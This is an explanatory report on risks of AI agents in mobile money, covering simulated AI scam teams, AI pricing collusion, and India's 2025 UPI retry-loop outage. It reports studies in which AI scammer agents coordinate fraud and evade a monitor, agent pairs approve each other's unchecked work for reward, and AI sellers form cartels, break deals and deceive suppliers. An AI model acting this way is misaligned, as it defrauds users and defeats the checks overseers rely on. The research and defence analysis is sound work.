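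| Scammers' model | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 was about as persuasive in private as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but defrauded more than twice as many users because it reached more of them. Its scammers kept their posts in other users' feeds by writing 1,548 public comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's. Posting a lot was not enough, since Qwen-2.5-72B wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 but defrauded only 2% of users.

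Almost none of the models refused to take part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3% of the time, and only Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how often current models would refuse.

### Teamwork, long conversations and team size

When Ren and colleagues removed private communication between scammers in the DeepSeek-R1 team, the share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%. In one recorded case, a lead scammer told others to pose as relatives or officials. A victim who distrusts one stranger may give in when a second, apparently unrelated person confirms the story.

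Longer conversations also helped the scammers. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 11% of conversations limited to 5 rounds, 27% at 10 rounds and 60% at 40. AI agents can sustain such long conversations more easily than human scammers can.

Making the whole simulation ten times larger hardly changed the final share of victims, which went from 18% to 16.5%. Adding ordinary users without adding scammers lowered the share.

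| Scammers | Ordinary users | Share defrauded | Number defrauded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| 10 | 200 | 7.5% | 15 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.4% | 7 |

This fall is partly because ten scammers can hold only a limited number of conversations. The 41% is not a forecast for real networks, where scammers presumably make up far less than one account in eleven.

The fraud rate depended as much on the model playing the victims as on the model playing the scammers. DeepSeek-V3 scammers defrauded 11% of users played by Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% of those played by the larger Qwen-2.5-72B and 1% of those played by DeepSeek-V3. These results apply more to AI agents that read messages for their users than to people.

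### The defences

Ren and colleagues tried three defences against DeepSeek-V3 scammers.

| Defence | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 46% |
| Warning labels on posts and private chats | 10% | 50% |
| An AI monitor that bans suspected scammers | 3% | 7% |
| Every user encouraged to warn others | 2% | 13% |

The warning labels may have had no effect. The difference between 15% and 10% is five users, and the same scammers defrauded 11% or 12% of users in other runs without any defence. Ren and colleagues interpret the higher success rate in private chats as a sign that the scammers adapted to the warnings. But the two rates are consistent with 11 successes in 24 conversations and 10 in 20, a gap that chance could easily produce.

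The other two defences had much larger effects. The monitor read public posts and comments, and it banned no ordinary users. When the remaining scammers could study what their banned partners had done, the share the monitor caught fell from about 90% to 75%. One scammer escaped by posting mostly about art and charity, with an occasional urgent request for money. Warnings between users worked nearly as well when only half of the users took part.

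A mobile money operator could not simply copy this monitor. If the scam takes place on Facebook or WhatsApp, the operator sees the payment but not the conversation, and the social network doesn't see the payment. Warnings between users would be easier to copy. For example, the operator could let victims report a number and show the report to the next person who tries to pay it.

### Groups with and without a leader

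*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that groups without a leader did more harm than groups with one. The two studies differ too much to compare their numbers directly.

| | *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (July) | *When AI Agents Collude Online* (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious and ordinary AI agents | 100 and 900 | Usually 10 and 100 |
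| Malicious AI agents' model | Mainly Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 models |
| Goal | Spread false news, or boost dishonest sellers with fake reviews | Get victims to send money |
| Private chats with victims | No | Yes |
| Coordination compared | A leader or no leader | Private communication or none |
| Measure of harm | Likes, reposts, sales and profits | Users defrauded |

In the July study, some groups of malicious AI agents had a leader that assigned tasks, while in others each agent watched its partners' posts and chose its own actions. The leaderless groups got more likes and reposts for false news and earned more for dishonest sellers. Ren and colleagues explain that agents following one leader came to behave alike, while those without a leader tried a wider range of tactics.

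This result may not hold for scams that depend on private conversations. Qwen-2.5-7B is a small model that did not turn a single private chat into a fraud in the November study, and it might also be too weak to lead a team well. That study did not compare teams with and without a leader, but its most successful model, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes produced a leader without being told to.

The July study also found that many quiet accounts spread false news better than one busy account, even when the total amount of activity was the same. A single malicious AI agent reduced the spread of false news, while groups of more than ten increased it. Fraudsters who contact victims by text message would need many SIM cards to take advantage of this, but those who work through social media might not.

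### Coordination with and without instructions

Both studies support the claim that AI agents can coordinate a fraud when told to. The scammer agents in the November study divided the work among themselves, but the criminal goal came from their instructions. Neither study tested whether AI agents that shop or pay bills for honest users would start defrauding people together.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of an AI team a secret channel without telling them to misuse it. With 11 of 19 models, the pair gained some advantage over its teammates. This is weak evidence, because about half the models would show a gain by chance even if the channel had no effect. The pair's messages became clearly more collusive with only 2 models. When the researchers told the pair to favour itself, 15 models showed the advantage and 15 sent clearly more collusive messages.

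AI agents may also accept an offer to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered AI players in two games a secret tool and told them it was unfair to others. Ten of 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but always accepted the same secret messaging tool when the description didn't mention the unfairness. Accepting an advantage in a game is far from stealing, and someone had to make the offer, but a fraudster could make a similar offer to a customer's AI agent.

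The clearest case of unprompted collusion comes from *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), in which pairs of AI agents checked each other's work on computer code. The rules forbade them to approve work without seeing its complete log, but the logs were too long to send, and approving usually earned more reward. Many pairs began approving each other's work anyway, while pairs that never received rewards followed the rule. After Cahyono told the colluding pairs that the rewards had stopped, they still approved each other's work in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion. Letting the agents send complete logs also made them reject nearly all faulty work.

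Training can reduce this behaviour. In one evaluation in *PROVE* (2026), only one collusive episode remained after training. One agent had written that it would accept its partner's work if the partner accepted its own, "prioritizing reward maximization". Both agents went back to rejecting each other's work in the next episode.

Something similar could happen in mobile money if developers rewarded AI agents for completed purchases. A buyer's agent might stop asking for the proof of delivery its user requires, and the seller's agent might stop offering it. Skipping the proof would go against the user's instructions and make fraud easier, but neither agent would have set out to steal. None of these experiments shows AI agents with honest users starting a scam of their own.

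### From first contact to cash

| Stage | In the November simulation? | What could stop it in mobile money |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Yes, through posts and private messages | SIM registration, if the scammers call or text |
| Building trust | Yes | Warnings from other users |
| Payment | Yes, as a simple transfer | The recipient's registered name, the PIN and account limits |
| Moving money through mule accounts | No | SIM registration, account limits and fraud monitoring |
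| Cash withdrawal | No | Identity checks by cash agents and frozen accounts |

The first two stages take most of the labour in some real scams. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with romance scam operations in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, while managers handled the rest, including collecting and laundering the money.

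Gressel and colleagues also had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one a human operator and the other an AI agent, without telling them that one was an AI. Participants did what the AI agent asked 46% of the time and what the human operators asked 18% of the time. The sample is small and the test stopped short of theft, but it involved real people, unlike the simulations.

Paying was easier in the simulation than it would be on M-PESA, which shows the recipient's name and requires a PIN. A victim might notice that "Grace" wants the money sent to a man called Peter. But a scammer who has spent weeks gaining the victim's trust can say that Peter is a brother or an accountant, and a second AI agent can play Peter.

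Account limits would do little against a small team. If 41 victims each sent 5,000 shillings, the total would be 205,000, well below M-PESA's daily limit of 500,000 per account. If 4,100 victims did, the total would be 20.5 million, and moving it in a day would take at least 41 accounts. The fraudsters could use fewer accounts over more days, but each extra day would give victims more time to complain and the operator more time to freeze the money.

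The simulated scammers received their accounts for free. SIM registration would make accounts harder to get, though the Fuliza group allegedly got around it by using other people's identity details.

Mule accounts are also hard to spot. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes bank accounts that behave like ordinary customers' at first. A model that combined many signals raised the yield of a monitoring system's alerts from 61% to 89%. No single pattern is enough to identify a mule account. A market trader's account receives payments from many others every day, and *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that this pattern occurs in both honest and criminal activity.

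A cash agent's identity check at withdrawal can deter a money mule or help the police find one later, but it does not show where the money came from. The operator has to freeze the account beforehand to stop the withdrawal, but a victim who still trusts the scammer may not complain until weeks after the cash is gone.

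## Experiments in which AI sellers kept prices high

AI sellers can cost customers money without deceiving anyone. In simulated markets, AI models setting prices for two competing sellers kept those prices well above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. In Germany, petrol stations' profit margins rose in small local markets where every station appeared to have adopted pricing software. There are no known studies of this effect in mobile money. The risk is probably highest for merchants' online prices and lowest for operators' fees.

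### Two sellers in numbers

Suppose two online shops sell similar phone chargers that cost them $1 each, and each shop sets its price once a day. Every day, 100 customers choose between the first charger, the second and buying nothing. A shop that charges p dollars has a weight of e^(4(2 − p)), which grows as its price falls. Its daily sales are 100 times its weight, divided by the sum of both shops' weights and 1, where the 1 represents buying nothing.

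| Prices | First shop's daily profit | Second shop's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| First charges $1.66, second stays at $1.92 | About $41.20 | About $20 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because when both shops charge it, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. The two shops earn the most in total when both charge $1.92. Customers then pay 31% more per charger and buy 73 a day instead of 94.

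The first shop gains about $7.40 by undercutting the $1.92 price for a day. If the second shop notices overnight and both charge $1.47 the next day, each earns about $11.50 less that day than at $1.92, so the first shop loses more than it gained. If the second shop takes three days to notice, the first gains about $22, and both must charge $1.47 for two days to cancel that gain. Fast retaliation therefore makes undercutting unattractive, and software can retaliate faster than a shopkeeper.

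### Simple learning programs

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested a market with the same costs and customer behaviour. The sellers were programs that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only what both sellers had charged in the previous period. It kept a score for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all, and adjusted the scores according to the profits that followed. It picked prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the highest-scoring one.

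The programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit available above the competitive level. At 85%, each of the charger shops would earn about $32 a day.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. In most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Programs without memory of past prices stayed close to the competitive level, which supports the idea that retaliation kept prices high.

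The programs kept less of the extra profit when there were more sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. They also learned slowly, taking 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting. At one price change a day, that is more than 2,300 years, though prices began to rise much earlier. A small shop could not train such a program through sales to its own customers.

### AI models as sellers

Language models can keep prices high without this training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in a market for 300 periods. Each period, each seller received its costs, prices and its own sales from the last 100 periods, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told how customers responded to prices or that its competitor was also an AI model. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

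The researchers then varied the end of the instruction. One version told the AI seller not to "take actions which undermine profitability". Another reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more, which GPT-4 could already state when asked. A third gave the same reminder and added that earlier profit is better than later profit.

| Model and wording | Average price | Average profit per seller |
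|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | $1.47 | $22.29 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | $1.69 | $28.62 |
| GPT-4, the same, but told to prefer earlier profit | $1.69 | $28.25 |
| GPT-4, told not to undermine profitability | Higher, sometimes above $1.92 | Close to the joint maximum |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | $1.79 | $27.19 |
| Joint maximum | $1.92 | $33.75 |

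The GPT-5.2 result comes from a February 2026 repeat of the experiment, so two years of progress had not removed the problem. In a follow-up study, Fish and others found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

GPT-4 wrote warnings against starting a price war in some of its notes, which may be one reason prices were high. To test whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an AI seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erased its other notes. Prices rose by about 4 cents. They fell by about 4 cents when the inserted sentence was about undercutting instead.

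The evidence of retaliation is weaker than in the Q-learning experiment. Even with the wording that led to the highest prices, a GPT-4 seller charged only about 1 cent less in the period after its competitor charged 10 cents less. In the charger example, a response that mild would leave undercutting profitable. Calvano and colleagues caution that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers may have failed to find a better strategy. That may partly explain the GPT-4 sellers' high prices. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different wordings, one of which included a reminder that lower prices increase sales volume, the seller with the reminder charged less and earned more than its rival.

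Customers overpay in either case, but high prices should be less stable when they depend on merchants not noticing that they could profit by rewording one sentence. Many merchants would have no reason to look for this, however. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no.

### Tests with newer models

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that identical AI sellers that valued future profit kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the sellers weakened this effect, which matters because merchants won't always use the same model with the same instructions. A plain instruction not to collude lowered prices further, to between $1.03 and $1.05, which was barely above cost and below the competitive level. Few merchants would choose an instruction that removes nearly all their profit, so a marketplace or regulator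 would probably have to require it.

In these experiments, the AI sellers could influence each other only through prices. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, runs a contest in which models manage vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. These models can also make explicit agreements, because they can email one another under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026).

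Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. Its successor Opus 4.8 did this less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

These agreements can be fragile. In a July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost the sellers $1.50. Once its competitors agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Its customers still paid 64 cents a bottle above cost.

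In the latest results, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no price collusion among these three models in September, although all three deceived their suppliers. The models played only four games together, and a group that colludes in one game out of three would still have about a 20% chance of not colluding in any of four games.

### German petrol stations

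The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied them around 2017, when AI pricing software became widely available in Germany. Stations had to report price changes to the authorities in real time, and apps passed the prices on to drivers. This helped drivers find cheap petrol, but it also let software track every competitor's prices.

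Nobody published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title. For each station, the researchers looked for sudden changes in four things:

- how often it changed its price in a day
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how it responded to crude oil prices
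- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. For example, a new manager might buy software and raise prices. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's head office can encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to one station's manager.

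By this method, adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average, but it had no such effect at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted it, and did not rise otherwise. Better demand prediction alone is hard to square with this pattern, because it should also have helped stations without competitors.

The timing also fits. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The stations then became quicker to match each other's price cuts, but not increases. A station that expects its competitor to match every cut has little reason to lower its price.

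The first step is the weakest, because the researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing and then measured what happened to prices. The estimates also changed between versions. In the draft, the researchers used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by 9% on average. The large effect in markets where every station adopted is more convincing because it barely changed between versions.

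### Where mobile money prices could be affected

Online shops that take mobile money come closest to these experiments. They can see one another's prices, change their own at any time and let an AI model do both. The risk of AI sellers keeping prices high is greatest for goods that only two or three shops sell. It is much lower in a street market where traders haggle, because software has no posted price to follow. AI sellers could also keep prices high where customers pay by card, so keeping AI agents away from mobile money accounts would not prevent the problem.

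Many small merchants might also use the same pricing app. Many German petrol stations adopted one company's software, according to Harrington (2024). A shared supplier could make AI sellers more alike, and Clark and Ershov warn that a supplier using data from several competitors could coordinate their prices.

AI buyers could push prices down or help keep them high. If they compared every shop, undercutting would win more customers and prices should fall. But many AI buyers in Microsoft's simulated market accepted the first offer they received. If customers never compared prices, a charger shop that cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 would not sell any extra chargers, and its daily profit would drop from $33.75 to about $24. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on a related problem, in which marketplaces and sellers separately learn to exploit AI shoppers' biases.

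Tacit collusion is less certain for loan offers. Several lenders may compete for the same borrower, and software can change an offer in seconds, but lenders can't collude this way unless they can see what competitors charge, which can be hard with loans. In Malawi, Airtel's real late fees differed from its published ones, so a competitor's software would have matched the wrong price. Offers tailored to each borrower would be even harder to follow, unless the lenders shared a supplier that could see them all. Hidden prices would not necessarily be low, since borrowers can't compare them either.

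AI sellers have less room to influence operators' fees for transfers and withdrawals. If an operator publishes its tariff and changes it once a year, a competitor's manager can read it as easily as software can. If a regulator must approve each change, competitors also have to wait for approval before they can retaliate. A legal maximum would limit what AI sellers could charge, though competitors might all charge the maximum.

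The number of operators also matters. Uganda's two dominant operators resemble the sellers in these experiments, but they could keep fees high without AI. In Kenya, M-PESA has hardly anyone to collude with, so high fees there would be a problem of market power, whether or not it used AI to set them. Overcharging by a cash agent is a separate problem, because the agent is breaking the operator's price list.

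### Price data that would reveal the problem

Mobile money records don't usually show what a customer bought or what it cost the shop. A payment of 1,900 shillings could be for one expensive charger or two cheap ones.

A regulator would need each shop's sales, wholesale costs and posted prices for the same product, including the time of every price change. Suppose two shops buy a charger for 1,000 shillings and sell it for 1,500. A year after they start using AI pricing, both charge 1,900. If the wholesale price has risen to 1,400, their margin is still 500 shillings and there may be nothing to investigate. If the wholesale price is still 1,000, their margin has grown by 80%, to 900 shillings.

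Even then, demand might have increased, so the regulator should compare the shops with similar ones that still set prices by hand. The German results suggest looking for margins that rise only after all competitors adopt, and for price cuts that competitors match at once while ignoring increases. Quick matching alone proves little, because shops in fierce competition do it too. The data should cover well over a year after adoption, or the regulator could miss a slow rise like the one in Germany.

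The regulator would also need to know when each shop started using AI pricing, which model it used and what instructions it gave. Even then, high prices would not necessarily be illegal. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a company doesn't break competition law just by adopting pricing software on its own, because the authorities look for communication between competitors.

These experiments also suggest testing pricing software in simulated markets. A regulator could force one AI seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, and see whether the other retaliates before prices rise again. For sellers that use language models, the regulator would have to repeat the test many times because the models' answers vary, and run it again whenever a merchant changed the model or the wording of its instructions.

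## India's 2025 payment outage and the risk of automated loops

On 12 April 2025, about half of all payments on UPI, India's instant payment system, failed for two hours, and about a fifth failed for another three. Software at some banks had flooded UPI with requests to check whether earlier payments had gone through. AI agents did not cause the outage, but they also need to know whether a payment worked and may ask again if the answer is slow. Other loops could form in a household's budget, or when many AI agents pay at the same moment. None of these loops is known to have involved AI agents in mobile money.

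### What happened on 12 April

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, told banks that the failure occurred because some of them were overusing "Check Transaction", an API that reports whether a payment succeeded (Gupta, 2025, *UPI outage caused due to certain banks, says NPCI*). Their software sent one request after another without waiting for replies. According to Outlook Money's *UPI Outage Attributed To Surge In API Calls From Banks, Says NPCI*, some of the requests concerned payments from earlier days.

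Payments began to fail at 11:40 am. UPI runs at three sites at once so that the others can carry on if one breaks down. NPCI followed its standard procedure and took some sites out of service, but this helped only a little because the sites were failing from too many requests. NPCI also told the banks responsible to stop using the status check. It applied a temporary fix at 4:15 pm, and success rates were back to normal by 4:40.

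UPI handled an average of 613 million payments a day in June 2025, according to StartupTalky's *NPCI Blames Partner Bank Glitches for UPI Outage Affecting Millions*. At that rate, roughly 40 million payment attempts would have failed during the five hours. This estimate is rough because traffic varies through the day and many people would have retried the same payment.

The status checks explain only this outage. Unnamed sources told Rediff (2025) that fluctuations in telecom networks disrupted UPI on 26 March and that a separate network fault disrupted it on 2 April.

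### How slow replies create more requests

A retry loop starts with a small delay and can build up as follows:

1. The receiving bank is slow to confirm a payment.
2. The payer's bank asks UPI whether the payment went through.
3. No answer arrives, so the bank's software asks again.
4. UPI has more requests to answer, and its replies to every bank slow down.
5. Software at other banks starts to repeat its requests too.

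Suppose a system can answer 10,000 status requests a second, and programs need to check 8,000 payments a second.

| Times a program asks about each payment | Requests per second | Requests left unanswered each second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 14,000 |

A short fault that makes every program send its request twice will overload this system. The overload continues after the fault ends because slow replies cause the programs to keep resending requests. It ends only when the programs stop resending or somebody blocks their requests.

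The Indian outage probably involved both a loop of this kind and banks working through lists of old payments, but it is unclear how much of it was the loop. The Free Press Journal's *UPI Status Check Rules Tightened, NPCI Moves To Prevent Repeat Outages* reports that banks sent too many checks when the receiving bank didn't respond, which fits the loop's first steps. But some checks were on payments from earlier days, and these are unlikely to have been reactions to a slow reply. They look more like banks going through a backlog, and NPCI later banned banks from sending status checks in batches.

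NPCI's *Guideline on usage of UPI API’s* (2020) already allowed banks to use these APIs only to process a customer's transaction, to manage risk and fraud, or for purposes NPCI had specified. An industry participant quoted in Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025) said nobody enforced the existing limits on status checks, because UPI's members trusted one another.

### The limits that followed

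NPCI issued new limits two weeks after the outage. Banks must wait 90 seconds before the first status check and may make at most three checks within two hours, according to the Indian stockbroker Upstox. Eastern Mirror reports that if UPI has no record of the payment, the bank should consult the settlement files, which list completed payments, or send a single request to the separate dispute system. *UPI to get faster from today* (Singh, 2025) reports that NPCI also shortened the response time for important APIs to 10 seconds, effective 16 June. This should reduce the need for programs to repeat requests.

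A second set of rules, issued in May and in force by the end of July, covers other automated requests. Mondaq's *NPCI Guidelines on UPI and API Usage* describes a daily limit on balance checks, and BOOM's *NPCI Rolls Out New Limits On UPI Balance Checks, Among Other Guidelines* describes restrictions at busy times (10 am to 1 pm and 5 pm to 9:30 pm).

| Type of request | Limit | What it would mean for an AI agent |
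|---|---|---|
| Status check | First after 90 seconds, at most three in two hours | It may have to tell its user that the outcome is unknown |
| Balance check | 50 a day per customer in each app | One check every 29 minutes, if spread over the whole day |
| Scheduled payment | One attempt and three retries, outside busy hours | It can't keep trying until money arrives |
| Request that no customer started | Banks restrict and queue these in busy hours | It may have to wait, if the bank counts its requests as automated |

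If a user tells an AI agent to monitor their balance, it is unclear how the last limit applies, because either the customer or the software could be considered to have started each check. NPCI had little reason to consider this question in 2025, but it will probably have to settle it before it lets AI agents pay through UPI. NPCI had put that plan on hold by September 2026, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026).

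The 90-second wait probably matters more than the limit of three checks. UPI handled about 20 billion payments in August 2025, or roughly 7,500 a second. If banks used all three checks on every payment, UPI would have to answer more than 22,000 checks a second. But most payments finish within seconds, so few should still need checking after 90 seconds.

There is little evidence on whether the limits worked. NPCI's log of its own systems shows 100% uptime in each month from May to August 2025, but it also shows 100% for 61 of the 62 months before March 2025, so four more months at 100% would have been likely even without the new rules.

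The log also omits some failures. It gives April's uptime as 99.72%, which matches the two hours when half of payments failed but seems to exclude the three hours when a fifth failed. Counting all five hours would give 99.3%. The log has no entry for the 2 April outage and doesn't cover failures in banks' own systems, which NPCI blamed for a later disruption in 2025.

A better test would compare the number of status checks before and after the limits, but NPCI doesn't appear to have published those figures. It did become stricter about approving new payment apps. Kawale (2025), in *NPCI authorised fewer new third-party UPI apps in 2025 after April outage*, counts 13 approvals in 2025, five of them only for closed groups of users.

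UPI payments have failed again since then. On 30 November 2026, customers in Mysuru couldn't pay through Google Pay or PhonePe, and cash machines also had problems. Star of Mysore's *Server glitch hits UPI transactions* (2026) blamed a server problem. The cash machine problems suggest a wider banking fault rather than another flood of status checks.

### One million AI agents checking on M-PESA payments

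Suppose one million M-PESA customers, about one in 41, use AI agents. A slowdown leaves all their payments unconfirmed, and each agent checks the outcome three times within a minute. M-PESA would receive 3 million requests in that minute, or 50,000 a second.

| Measure | Number per second |
|---|---|
| Average M-PESA transactions, year to March 2026 | 1,470 |
| M-PESA's capacity before its September 2025 upgrade | 4,500 |
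| Capacity after the upgrade | 6,000 |
| Capacity stated by Safaricom's chief executive in 2026 | 10,000 |
| Capacity that the upgraded system could reach | 12,000 |
| Status requests in this example | 50,000 |

The upgrade figures come from *Safaricom Unveils Largest-Ever M-PESA Upgrade* (Onyeagoro, 2025). The figure of 10,000 transactions per second is less certain. Business Today Kenya quotes it from a speech in which the chief executive, Peter Ndegwa, also said that M-PESA handles nearly 500 million transactions a day, whereas the annual total that Wakoba reports works out to 127 million a day. A capacity of 10,000 would also put Safaricom ahead of its plan, reported in TechCabal's *Safaricom targets 8,000 transactions per second in M-PESA upgrade by 2026* (2025), to reach almost 8,000 by the end of 2026.

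The example doesn't show that M-PESA would fail, because its published capacity is for transactions, not status requests. A payment requires M-PESA to check the PIN, balance and limits, change two accounts and send two text messages, while a status request only requires it to look up a record. It can probably answer far more status requests than it can make payments, but Safaricom doesn't appear to publish a figure for status requests.

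Status requests move no money, but they can stop payments if both depend on the same computers. On 12 April, the banks' status checks slowed UPI so much that payments failed. M-PESA's upgraded system, like UPI, runs at several sites at once, but the UPI outage suggests that this would not be enough to protect it from a flood of requests.

Timing matters as much as the number of requests. If the AI agents spread the same 3 million requests evenly over two hours, M-PESA would receive about 420 a second. But if a million payments stalled in the same second and every agent waited exactly 90 seconds before checking, a million requests would arrive together. Developers can prevent this by adding a random delay to each agent's wait. If the first checks were spread evenly over ten minutes, M-PESA would receive about 1,700 a second.

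An AI agent could cause more harm by repeating a payment than by checking its status too often, because excessive checks only slow the system down, while a second payment can take the user's money twice. On M-PESA, a customer who receives a payment prompt could refuse the second payment, but an agent using a business's payout credentials could send it without that prompt.

Ordinary software repeats requests according to rules a programmer wrote, but an AI agent may decide for itself to try again, perhaps because its user has asked why the rent hasn't gone through. Developers should therefore set the waiting time between attempts and the maximum number of attempts in the payment tool, so that the AI model can't override them. The operator also needs its own limit, because it can't rely on every user to install a well-designed tool.

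### An overdraft loop in one household

A loop can also develop slowly, with one AI agent and one account. In this hypothetical case, a family in Kisumu receives 2,300 shillings every Friday and owes a bill of 1,300 shillings every Tuesday. Their AI agent moves 1,000 shillings into savings each Friday and pays the bill when it falls due. It may use Fuliza, M-PESA's overdraft, if the balance is too low. (A standing order through M-Ratiba would simply fail.)

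The family's income exactly covers the bill and the savings, but one Saturday they spend 600 shillings on medicine. On Tuesday only 700 shillings are left, so the AI agent borrows 600 to pay the bill. Fuliza charges an access fee of 1.2% and a daily fee of 6 shillings, both including duty, so the loan has cost about 25 shillings by Friday.

Safaricom takes 625 shillings from Friday's pay, leaving 1,675. The AI agent moves 1,000 into savings as usual, which leaves 675 for a bill of 1,300. On Tuesday the agent has to borrow the missing 625.

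| Week | Balance before the bill | Borrowed on Tuesday | Fees by Friday | Taken from Friday's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 600 | 25 | 625 |
| 2 | 675 | 625 | 26 | 651 |
| 3 | 649 | 651 | 26 | 677 |
| 4 | 623 | 677 | 26 | 703 |

Each fee leaves less money for the next bill, so the next loan is larger. After ten weeks the family has paid 266 shillings in fees because of one purchase of 600 shillings. It has also put 11,000 shillings into savings, enough to clear the debt many times over. If Fuliza still waives the daily fee for the first three days, as it did for small loans in 2022, the fees total only about 76 shillings, but the debt still grows.

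A limit on the size of each payment would not prevent this, because the family wanted every payment. The mistake is saving while in debt, since the fee on the first loan is about 4% of the amount borrowed for three days, far more than any ordinary savings account pays. If the AI agent had to set aside money for the next bill before saving anything, it would save 375 shillings on the second Friday instead of 1,000, and the loop would end.

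The family could also stop the loop themselves, since it repeats only once a week. But they might not notice it, because the bill always gets paid and the savings keep growing. The app's provider may have little reason to tell them if it earns money from loans. Davidovic and Tourpe mention criticism of personal finance apps that recommended cash advances when a user's balance fell below a certain level. In the family's case, the AI agent itself would have caused the low balance.

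### When many AI agents act alike

Davidovic and Tourpe expect that if AI agents built on similar models all paid at once, payment systems would need more money on hand during the day, payment companies would settle late, and some users' payments would fail. The IMF published their note, but it doesn't necessarily represent the IMF's views.

Suppose a million AI agents pay their users' rent through M-PESA on the first of the month. If the payments were spread evenly over the day, they would add about 12 a second. If they were all made in the first minute after midnight, they would add almost 17,000 a second, well above the 10,000 that Ndegwa gave as M-PESA's capacity. The comparison is fair because these are payments rather than status requests.

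That alone need not cause an outage. If M-PESA kept the extra payments in a queue and worked at full capacity, it would clear them in about another minute. But the AI agents might treat the wait as a failure and start checking whether their payments had gone through, or paying again. Their similar behavior would then have set off a retry loop.

A shortage of money seems less likely. If a million AI agents each moved 1,000 shillings from M-PESA into bank savings one Friday morning, the banks holding M-PESA's cash would have to pay out a billion shillings. That should be manageable, since M-PESA handles about 100 billion shillings a day. Much of the research behind Davidovic and Tourpe's concern is about trading and large payments between banks, where the sums are far bigger.

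The best-known example from trading is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss in under half an hour. US regulators found that one investor's automated program had been selling a large number of futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date). Other firms' programs bought these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, as the price fell. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover.

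US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop again at 13% and close for the day at 20%.

Mobile money operators could not simply copy these rules. An exchange can halt trading when prices fall, but a payment system has no such price and would have to watch its queues and failure rates. A pause in payments would also do more harm. An investor who can't sell shares for 15 minutes usually loses little, while a passenger who can't pay the bus fare may be stranded. People and software would keep trying to pay during the pause, so the system could face a surge when it reopened. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices, but M-PESA treats completed payments as final.

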